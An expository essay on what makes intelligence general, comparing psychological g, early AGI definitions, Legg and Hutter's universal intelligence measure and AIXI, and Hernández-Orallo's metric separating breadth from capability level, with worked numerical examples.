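# What Makes Intelligence General: Competing Definitions, and Whether Generality Comes from Architecture or Scale

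## What "general" can mean

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems rather than just one. Psychologists use the phrase for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Writers who compare species use it for the human capacity to learn skills people aren't born with, such as farming, algebra and navigation, in contrast to a spider, which does little besides spin webs. AI researchers call the machine version artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they have never agreed on what a machine must do to qualify.

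Debates about general intelligence involve two questions: what would make an intelligence general, and whether that property comes from the design of a mind or from its size. Nobody can make much progress on the second question without defining "general" precisely, because the same system can be general on one definition and narrow on another.

### Four imagined systems

The first of four hypothetical systems is a chess program that beats every human player but will never do anything else. The second is a mediocre all-rounder that writes passable letters, keeps simple accounts and translates clumsily between forty languages, but no professional would hire it for any of these jobs. The third knows almost nothing at first but learns quickly, and after a week of practice it can play a card game, speak a dialect or use a lathe well. The fourth is an expert, equally strong in medicine, law and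 engineering, that stops after every step until a person types the next instruction.

| System | Generality | Capability level | Learning ability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | One game | Above every human | None after release | High during a game |
| All-rounder | Very broad | Low | Modest | Moderate |
| Fast learner | Narrow today, perhaps broad later | Low today | Very high | Moderate |
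| Step-by-step expert | Broad | High | Modest | Almost none |

Most people would hesitate to rank these four by intelligence. They are right to, since the systems differ in separate ways.

Generality is the breadth of tasks or environments a system can handle or learn to handle. It is separate from capability level, which is how well the system performs or how hard a task it can manage. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from the AI company Google DeepMind, calls the two breadth and depth. It rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and that year's ChatGPT as general but about level with an unskilled person. People easily confuse the two in conversation. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the journalist George Musser quotes the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas complaining that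 many people who talk of AGI now mean something superhuman, although a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and very narrow.

Breadth does depend on level in one respect: counting the tasks a system can handle requires deciding how well is well enough. The all-rounder does thousands of tasks better than a person with no training, but none well enough to charge money for, so its count is either thousands or zero depending on the bar. Morris and colleagues build this into their definition, which counts the tasks on which a system reaches a target level. Any statement that a system is general therefore depends on where the bar is set.

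Learning ability is harder to separate from generality. Whether a fast learner with few current skills counts as general depends on whether one includes what it could learn by next month. Morris and colleagues treat learning as part of generality, arguing that no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists learning as one of ten mental faculties, separate from memory and reasoning, so a system could do well on reasoning and badly on learning. How a definition treats learning matters most for tasks that differ greatly from what the system was built or trained for. On familiar tasks, a huge stock of knowledge and a talent for learning can produce the same answers, and an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell which produced them.

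Autonomy is how far a system sets and completes steps toward a goal without human direction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades several real systems on separate scales for autonomy and generality, each running from 0 to 5. A Waymo driverless car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality because it handles traffic without a driver but can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot released in 2022, got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality because it could translate, advise and write code but needed a person to start each task and check the result. These grades are judgements, not measurements, but it would be hard to argue that the car is more general than the chatbot or that the chatbot is more autonomous than the car.

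Autonomy also depends partly on permission. Morris and colleagues point out that greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't oblige anyone to grant it. A developer can build a very capable system and still have a person approve each step. An expert-level system that works one step at a time might be unable to continue alone, or its owners might not let it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that Morris and colleagues sort systems into only two categories, "narrow" and "general". The objection seems fair, because a car that can drive through an unfamiliar city is broader than a chess program but much narrower than a chatbot, so neither label fits it.

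### The g factor

Psychologists instead studied general intelligence by looking at how people's test scores vary together. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Charles Spearman (1904) compared children's results across school subjects and other measures. The table below gives the correlations among four of the six measures. A correlation of 0 means that a child's mark in one subject doesn't help predict the mark in the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the mark perfectly.

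| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | |
| French | 0.83 | – | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
| *Loading on g* | *0.96* | *0.88* | *0.80* | *0.75* |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Children who were good at French tended to be good at mathematics too, although the subjects have little obvious in common. Spearman proposed that each score depends on a general factor shared by all the tests, called *g*, and an ability specific to that test. The bottom row shows each subject's loading, which is its correlation with *g*. Much of the table can be reproduced using one number per child, their level of *g*. If Spearman's account were complete, the correlation between two subjects would equal the product of their loadings. For French and mathematics that gives 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66, against an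 observed 0.67. For English and mathematics it gives 0.60, against 0.64.

Larger sets of tests contain clusters, such as several verbal tests, whose scores correlate more closely than a single general factor, *g*, allows. Psychologists therefore now usually place *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities like reasoning and memory beneath it. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in intelligence test scores and also predicts school results, income and lifespan.

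Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of positive correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind contains hundreds of small, independent processes and every test draws on some of them. Any two tests will share a few processes, so people in whom those processes work well will do better on both tests, and all the correlations will be positive. On that account, *g* summarizes the scores but does not cause them. We cannot tell which account is correct from the data in a table like Spearman's.

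A more important limit for this subject is that the *g* factor describes how people in a population differ from one another, not how many things any one of them can do. If every child in Spearman's sample had known enough to score ten marks higher in every subject, the correlations would have been the same, because they depend on the differences between the children's scores and not on the group's average. In a town of identical copies of one gifted person, everyone could cook, sail and prove theorems, but their scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no *g* to find. Conversely, a population can have a strong *g* even if its members have few skills. If bees varied in overall health, the healthy ones might forage, navigate and build comb better than the sickly ones, which would produce a strong *g* even though every bee had the same handful of skills.

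Evidence suggests that the structure found between people does not simply carry over to variation within a single person. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* notes that *g* rests almost entirely on comparisons between individuals, and finds that one person's performance varies from day to day in a different pattern. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a study of children's development, found *g* robust across children but concluded that *g* alone does not organise change within each child. An IQ score estimates a person's standing on *g* relative to other people. A single AI system has no *g* of its own either, though researchers can calculate one that describes the differences within a collection of AI models.

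### Where the term AGI came from

The AI researchers who adopted the word "general" had *g* in mind, though it is a slightly awkward fit given what *g* measures. The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" predates them and appears in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is mostly about arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not need to be conscious or work like a brain.

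The term caught on separately, through a book on broadly capable AI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing in the early 2000s. They worried that their working title, "Real AI", would cause offence. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" in reply to an email asking friends for a better title. Goertzel did not love the term but liked its echo of the *g* factor. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He dates the exchange to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001.

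The early definitions gave the term two meanings before most people had heard of it, and each combines properties that the four imagined systems separate. Gubrud's combines breadth with a high level of capability. The one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book combines autonomy, breadth and learning, but sets no particular level of skill. It asks for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the solution of varied problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. The step-by-step expert would not meet the book's definition, however much it knew, because it lacks autonomy.

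*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction to the field that Wang still updates, lists several meanings of "general". A general system could be one that solves all problems, though Wang calls this reading naive and says no project has aimed at it. It could be one that solves every problem humans can solve, which is the meaning behind most current arguments about language models. It could also be one that solves every computable problem. In Wang's own research, a general system is one that can attempt any problem someone can represent to it, with no guarantee of success.

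### Turing-completeness

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed list of rules. A task is computable if some such machine can carry it out. Turing proved that a single machine can imitate any other, step by step, if a description of the other machine is written on its tape. A system with this power is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Almost every programming language is Turing-complete, and an ordinary computer falls short only because its memory is finite. But the definition leaves out how long a computation takes and where the program comes from. A home computer of 1980 with unlimited storage could run a modern language model, at perhaps one word in a lifetime, but it would never have produced the model by itself. Some computer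 scientists and philosophers hold that Turing-completeness is what makes human minds general. Even if they are right, the property doesn't distinguish the four imagined systems, since all of them could run on the same Turing-complete computer.

### Architecture and scale

The differences between the systems must then come from what is running and how much of it there is. Architecture is how a mind or AI system is organised, and people who argue about it often mean different parts of the system.

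"Architecture" sometimes means the design of a neural network. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. The design determines which units can influence which others. In the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each word in a passage can draw directly on the words before it, whereas many older designs compressed everything read so far into one running summary. Before neural networks became dominant, many AGI researchers worked on what they called cognitive architectures, which Wang describes as attempts to reproduce a set of mental functions, such as memory and reasoning, and get them to work together.

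Architecture can also mean how a network learns. Two networks with identical wiring might learn differently, one by predicting the next word of a text and the other by trial and error with rewards. A network whose connections freeze at release is also a different kind of learner from one whose connections keep changing with experience, even if their diagrams look the same.

"Architecture" can also refer to the memory and tools around the network, such as notes it can reread, a web browser, or a program that feeds its output back in for checking. The software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a task is called its harness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that adding tools or memory can change how autonomous a system is, and how complex a goal it can pursue, without changing the underlying model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the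 harness, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that this has an odd consequence, much like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a better harness doubles a model's score, that shows that architecture matters in this sense, but not whether transformers are the right kind of network.

Scale is quantity with the design held fixed. In AI, it covers the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) and the amount of training data and computation. In brains, it covers the number of neurons and the volume of tissue, which do not always rise together because some species pack their neurons more tightly than others. The brain's counterpart to architecture is its regions, the wiring between them, and the rules by which connections change with experience, while its counterpart to a harness might be pen and paper.

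The condition "with the design held fixed" is hard to meet. An AI company that trains a larger model usually changes the training method and the harness at the same time, and a species that evolves a larger brain does not keep the old wiring. Even a single improvement can change both design and scale. When developers train a model to reason at length before it answers, they change how it learns and also have it use far more computation on each question. Comparing the models before and after shows that something helped, but identifying the cause requires changing either design or scale while holding the other fixed.

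## Achieving goals in every computable environment: Legg and Hutter's definition

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition that would put a person, a dog, a fly and a chatbot on one scale. IQ could not do this, because it ranks people against one another and machines have no natural population to be ranked against. IQ tests also depend on the test-taker not having been built specially to pass them. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that Sanghi and Dowe gave IQ tests to a few simple algorithms in 2003, and that these scored about as well as people.

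### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter began by collecting about 70 existing informal definitions of intelligence in their survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Their own proposal, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), draws mainly on ten definitions, most of them by psychologists. One definition describes intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems, another as skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life.

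All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. They also assume a goal, because success requires one. Most stress learning or adapting, which would hardly matter if the individual already knew everything it would face. Legg and Hutter combined these features by defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts.

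Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including any that humans lack. Their one-sentence definition does not mention specific capacities such as reasoning, memory or planning.

### The formula

To make their definition exact, Legg and Hutter borrowed a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect reward. Nobody has to explain the task to the agent, just as a trainer can teach a dog a trick using only treats.

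In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a player that keeps count will eventually notice and change its guess. Most games, tests and jobs can be put in this form with a little ingenuity.

An agent's universal intelligence is then its expected reward in every environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

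Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent: any rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ (mu) | One environment: a rule that sets the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | All computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
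| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces environment μ |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of environment μ, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ (upsilon) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The limit on total reward settles how much early success should count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another averages only 0.2 while exploring for 80 rounds, then earns 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to pick a stopping point. Because they admit only environments whose rewards sum to at most 1, later rewards must eventually shrink, and each environment's rules determine how much an agent gains by giving up early reward for later reward.

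Restricting E to computable environments excludes those that no computer could simulate, most of which would have no pattern to learn anyway. Environments can still involve chance, because a computer can represent a coin's one-half probability of landing heads even though it cannot predict the toss.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. The answer 10 counts as correct only because the rule behind it is simpler.

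K, the Kolmogorov complexity, measures how simple an environment is by the length of the shortest program for its rules. Strings can be measured the same way. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits has a high K because there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself that produces it. An environment that needs 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 11 bits gets half that.

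Legg and Hutter accept that a preference for simplicity sometimes fails. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and the man then shoots the player. A dim player who missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter want a measure that favours the sensible player on average across many environments.

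*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. This objection seems fair, because the number puzzle shows only that people who write intelligence tests expect simple patterns, not that a definition of intelligence should give half its weight to the simplest environments.

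### A case with three environments

A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose there are only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. A generalist gets half the available reward in all three.

| | Simplest (weight 1/2) | Middle (weight 1/4) | Most complex (weight 1/8) | Υ |
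|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins, although it scores zero in two of the three environments. With equal weights, the generalist would have won, averaging 0.5 against the specialist's 0.33. The formula combines breadth and capability level into a single number, so a high score can come from doing moderately well in many environments or very well in a few heavily weighted ones. Other researchers have since proposed metrics that report breadth and capability level separately.

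Legg and Hutter argue that the formula does penalise narrow systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. But Deep Blue's score is also low because chess has a small weight in the formula, since its rules take a fairly long program to write down. An equally narrow system devoted to a trivial task would be penalised much less.

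The imbalance is large in the full definition too. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a K of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight. As they point out, a genius who was not very good at simple things would score badly. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, and suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

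### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives the simpler ones more credence, using the weights 2^(−K). After each observation, it lowers its credence in the environments that made it unlikely. To choose each action, it works through every possible future in each remaining environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

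AIXI ranks first because of how the formula was built. Legg and Hutter derived it from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to fit AIXI, and the probabilities AIXI initially assigns to environments are the same as the weights the formula gives them. AIXI's top rank is therefore not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for something would require knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those never finish running, and there is no general method for identifying them. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would be infeasible. But AIXI can be approximated, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite an approximation that learned tic-tac-toe and a form of Pac-Man from rewards alone, without knowing the rules at the start.

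### Design and computing cost

The formula depends only on what an agent does, not on how it works. The philosopher Ned Block had objected to this kind of definition by imagining a machine that converses convincingly but looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it performs well in a wide range of environments. Critics can reasonably reply that this leaves out part of what people mean by intelligence, but it keeps the definition free of assumptions about brains or computers.

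The definition also leaves out how much computation an agent uses. Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", but Legg and Hutter think requiring this scarcity is either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their measure does favor agents that learn in fewer attempts, because slow learners miss rewards along the way.

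On this definition, a brain, a transformer and a lookup table that behaved identically would be equally intelligent. A larger or better-designed network would count as more intelligent only if it earned more reward. The definition is compatible with both sides of the dispute over architecture and scale, but it is not evidence for either.

### Which machine measures simplicity?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in one programming language can take a page in another. K therefore depends on the choice of reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

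Switching universal machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A few hundred bits make little difference for a very long string, but the weights in the formula halve with each bit, so a change of only 10 bits can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. Such changes can affect rankings. In the three-environment case, if a different machine gave the weights in reverse order, the specialist's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay at 0.4375.

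Legg and Hutter knew of this problem, but they expected that for highly capable agents, switching from one simple machine to another would have only a minor effect. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved that the effect can be extreme if the machine is not a sensible one. Under any version of the measure, an AIXI built on a different reference machine can score almost as low as possible. The paper also proved that every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

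Their main construction is a machine that gives AIXI what they call a dogmatic prior. For any rule of behaviour, however poor, they can choose the machine so that AIXI starts with a strong belief that the world will behave normally while it follows the rule, but will give zero reward forever once it departs from it. AIXI will then obey the rule as long as it expects some minimum reward for doing so, which can be very small. It never discovers the mistake, because while it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no threat. In one of their examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones and follows a rule that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

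The trouble arises because an agent that acts may never try the action that would show it was wrong. When an agent only predicts, each new observation corrects it, and a change of machine adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter discuss a modified agent that explores more and whose long-run performance does not depend on the machine, but it has to take actions that it predicts will probably be very harmful or dangerous.

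It may well be true that these machines are contrived and that a natural one would give sensible rankings, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation yields no definite ranking. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translation to and from some trusted machine, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine. Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the strengths of their measure in 2007, but by 2015 Leike and Hutter were calling it "entirely subjective".

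### Turning the definition into a test

Since no program can compute K, no program can compute an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the mathematical definition of randomness. That definition is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, and statisticians test for as many patterns as they can. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test on the same principle.

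Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already made a more thorough revision. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They replace K with a computable measure, the program's length plus a term for the environment's longest response time. The agent faces a limited sample of environments, for a limited time in each.

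They also filter the environments. Many simple ones give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't be used to measure its intelligence. In the anytime test, the agent must always be able to affect its later rewards. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a random agent must average zero. Otherwise, a fast but stupid agent could build up a good score just by acting a lot.

One of their examples has three cells, each with a button. A white ball and a black ball appear in two different cells. Pressing the button for the cell with the white ball gives a reward of 1, the cell with the black ball gives −1, and the empty cell gives 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. One that always presses the second averages −0.25, and one that presses at random averages 0. An agent that learned to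 follow the white ball would average 1. A chimpanzee could take the same test with bananas as the reward.

The anytime test also adapts to the agent, starting with easy environments and moving on to harder ones, with more time for each, as the agent succeeds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare this to a random collection of video games. Simple environments dominate the score much less, because a capable agent soon moves on to harder ones.

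Researchers then built a simplified prototype and tried it on people and AI algorithms, but *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". This failure does not refute the definition behind the prototype, but it shows that making the measure computable was only part of the difficulty. The choice of reference machine still affects which environments the test generates. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also acknowledge that randomly generated environments will almost never contain other intelligent beings, although dealing with other people takes up much of human intelligence. They suggest deliberately adding other agents to the environments.

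### General relative to which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every definition of general intelligence depends on weights. On this view, "this system is an AGI" is incomplete, like "this town is 40 miles away", until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up (the distribution), how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. If Legg and Hutter also name a reference machine, they specify all of these except the resources.

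Whether a system passes a given threshold can depend on how weight is distributed across tasks. If a system does well on one task and badly on another, it will pass any threshold between its two scores when all the weight falls on the first task, and fail it when all the weight falls on the second. Legg and Hutter's weights are one distribution among many. They rely on these weights being unequal when they answer critics who cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which concerns averages in which every possible problem counts equally.

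Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile, in that "arbitrarily small" changes in the task distribution can destroy it. The theorem behind this claim proves only that a change can do so if it is large enough to use up the system's margin above the threshold for generality. Suppose a system counts as general if it succeeds on at least 95% of tasks, weighted by how often they come up. Moving 6% of the weight onto a task it always fails will disqualify it. But if the system succeeds on 99%, moving 1% of the weight leaves it at about 98%, and it still qualifies. A system that passes comfortably is therefore not fragile in this sense.

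Judging a system by its worst task avoids the need to choose a distribution, and this works when the list of tasks is short and fixed. In the three-environment case, the generalist never falls below 0.5, whatever the weights, while the specialist can fall to zero. But Majumdar objects that adding a single hostile task to the list can ruin any system's result. Legg and Hutter's set of all computable environments already contains such a task, an environment that never gives any reward, whatever the agent does. Every agent, including AIXI, therefore scores zero when judged by its worst environment.

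## Measuring breadth separately from level

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence formula combines breadth and level of skill into one number, so a low score could mean that a system is narrow, weak or both. Some researchers have tried to report two numbers instead. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) observed that AI competitions kept adding tasks to discourage specialisation, but that it was unclear whether the best-performing methods were also the most general. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to measure breadth and level separately in a single person, animal or program.

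### Why evenness is not enough

The obvious measure of breadth, how evenly a system performs across tasks, can be misleading. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two agents that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. The questions are divided into six tasks of four. The first agent scores something on every task, while the second scores nothing on two of them, so the first looks broader. Sorting the questions by difficulty instead makes the second look broader, because it is reliable on easy questions and does much worse on harder ones. The first misses questions at every difficulty, including every question in one subject, which were spread across the tasks.

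Evenness also does not measure level. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) points out that an agent that succeeds at 10% of every kind of task is as even as one that succeeds at 85%.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define an agent as fully general if it "covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty", where difficulty reflects the resources a task demands. They favour easy tasks because both animals and computers have limited resources, such as brain capacity or processing power. If all tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, an agent succeeds most often by mastering the tasks that demand few resources before those that demand more.

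### Two numbers from one curve

The method starts with a graph. Difficulty, *h*, runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve, ψ(h), is the agent's success rate on tasks of that difficulty, from 0 to 1. Most curves fall as tasks get harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take both of their measures from this curve (the integrals run from zero difficulty upwards):

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
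|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh | The area under the curve |
| First moment | M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh | The same area, with each success weighted by its difficulty |
| Expected difficulty | H = M / Ψ | The average difficulty of the agent's successes |
| Spread | S = √((2H − Ψ) · Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²) | How far the successes depart from a clean cut-off |
| Generality | Γ = 1 / S | High when the spread is low |

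The term 2H − Ψ is zero when an agent passes everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. If that cut-off is 5, the agent's capability (Ψ) is 5 and the average difficulty of its successes (H) is 2.5, so 2H − Ψ is zero and so is the spread. If the agent swaps a success below the cut-off for one above it, its capability stays the same, but the average difficulty of its successes goes up, and so does the spread.

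Suppose three agents take a test with tasks at ten levels of difficulty, where level 1 covers difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 covers 1 to 2, and so on. The last column gives generality rescaled to run from −1 to +1, which allows comparisons between tests with different ranges of difficulty.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | First moment M | Spread S | Generality Γ | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
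| Passes everything up to level 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Passes half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fails everything up to level 5, passes everything beyond | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the second agent, 2M − Ψ² = 50 − 25 = 25, and the square root is 5. With equal numbers of tasks at each level, all three agents would average 50%, so we could not tell them apart by an ordinary test score. The first agent is also far more predictable, because once it has solved a task, we can expect it to solve any easier one.

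But the second agent could be a specialist in the usual sense, solving every verbal task at any level and no spatial ones. It could also be unreliable rather than narrow, solving some tasks of every kind but failing at random half the time. The curve is flat in both cases, so the formula gives both the same generality.

### People, rats and flower classifiers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing and new data on humans, other animals and AI systems. The generality figures below are averages of the rescaled measure.

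| Test | Who took it | Source of the difficulty ratings | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elithorn's mazes | 496 people | The task | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | The task | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | The task | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | The task | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, first difficulty measure | 419 classifiers | The task | 0.75 | −0.32 |
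| Iris flowers, second difficulty measure | 419 classifiers | The task | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Computer chess, Reykjavik 2005 | 12 programs | Other contestants | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Computer chess, Leiden 2015 | 9 programs | Other contestants | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 45 Atari games, difficulty set against a human score | 23 AI systems | Other contestants | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| 45 Atari games, difficulty set by ranking | 23 AI systems, a human score | Other contestants | 0.83 | −0.17 |
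| 49 other video games | 23 AI systems | Other contestants | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Other contestants | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | A reference group | 0.91 | 0.14 |

(The authors describe the Leiden chess field as the more general of the two, which contradicts their own figures, so those rows may be swapped.)

Nine of the thirteen correlations between capability and generality lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so in most of these tests a subject's capability would have been a poor way to predict its generality. This is decent evidence that the two properties can vary separately in practice. For example, in the letter series test, where a subject continues or completes a sequence of letters, two simple programs that look for arithmetic patterns reached high capability because they could solve some very hard sequences.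 But they failed easy sequences built on other patterns, and their generality was lower than most people's. On a separate test of learning from rewards, though, simple algorithms were about as capable as people and more general.

The large exception is object recognition, with a correlation of 0.92. Subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The correlation is based on only eight group results, and the pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty. A group that does well on almost all of them can't have very uneven results, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the set-up alone might explain the correlation.

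They also used the data to look for Spearman's "law of diminishing returns", the hypothesis that the *g* factor is weaker among abler people. In the new terms, it predicts that generality falls as capability rises. Only one of the iris results shows this at all clearly. I don't think this refutes Spearman, whose hypothesis was about differences between people, but it does count against the idea that skill has to come at the expense of breadth.

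The maze data show how different this kind of generality is from *g*. No single common factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in the 496 people's results. Yet some individuals had very high generality, while about 13% did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones, perhaps because they relied on a trick that suited only some mazes.

The numbers mean much less when compared across tests. Programs that sort 150 flowers into three species average 0.75 or more, while people solving mazes average 0.31, but this doesn't make the programs more general than people. The measure describes how an agent's successes are distributed within a test, not how broad the test is.

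### Choosing the difficulty scale

Another weakness, visible in the iris data, is that the results depend on how difficulty is measured. Both rows cover the same 419 programs sorting the same flowers, and only the difficulty measure differs. One measure counts a flower as hard if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. The other counts it as hard if a decision tree, which sorts flowers through a series of tests, needs many tests to classify it. Switching between the measures moves the correlation from −0.32 to 0.11 and changes which program ranks as the most general. Legg and Hutter's reference machine raises a similar problem, because an apparently technical choice made beforehand affects the ranking.

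Six of the thirteen rows measure difficulty by how other contestants performed. In the chess tournaments, for instance, a game's difficulty is the opponent's final score. This is reasonable, but it gives up the method's main advantage, because an agent's generality again depends on which other contestants took part.

A low generality score may even result from a faulty difficulty scale. The rats had to pick out a new smell from those they had met before, with up to 72 to remember. Experimenters usually score this test by counting correct choices in a row, assuming that a rat's memory fills up and then fails. But the rats' success rates changed only slightly as the number of smells rose, so their curves were nearly flat and their generality was low. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the test measures a fixed memory capacity, not as evidence that rats are unusually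 specialised. Someone who sees only a generality of 0.28 therefore can't tell whether the animals' abilities are uneven or the difficulty ratings are wrong.

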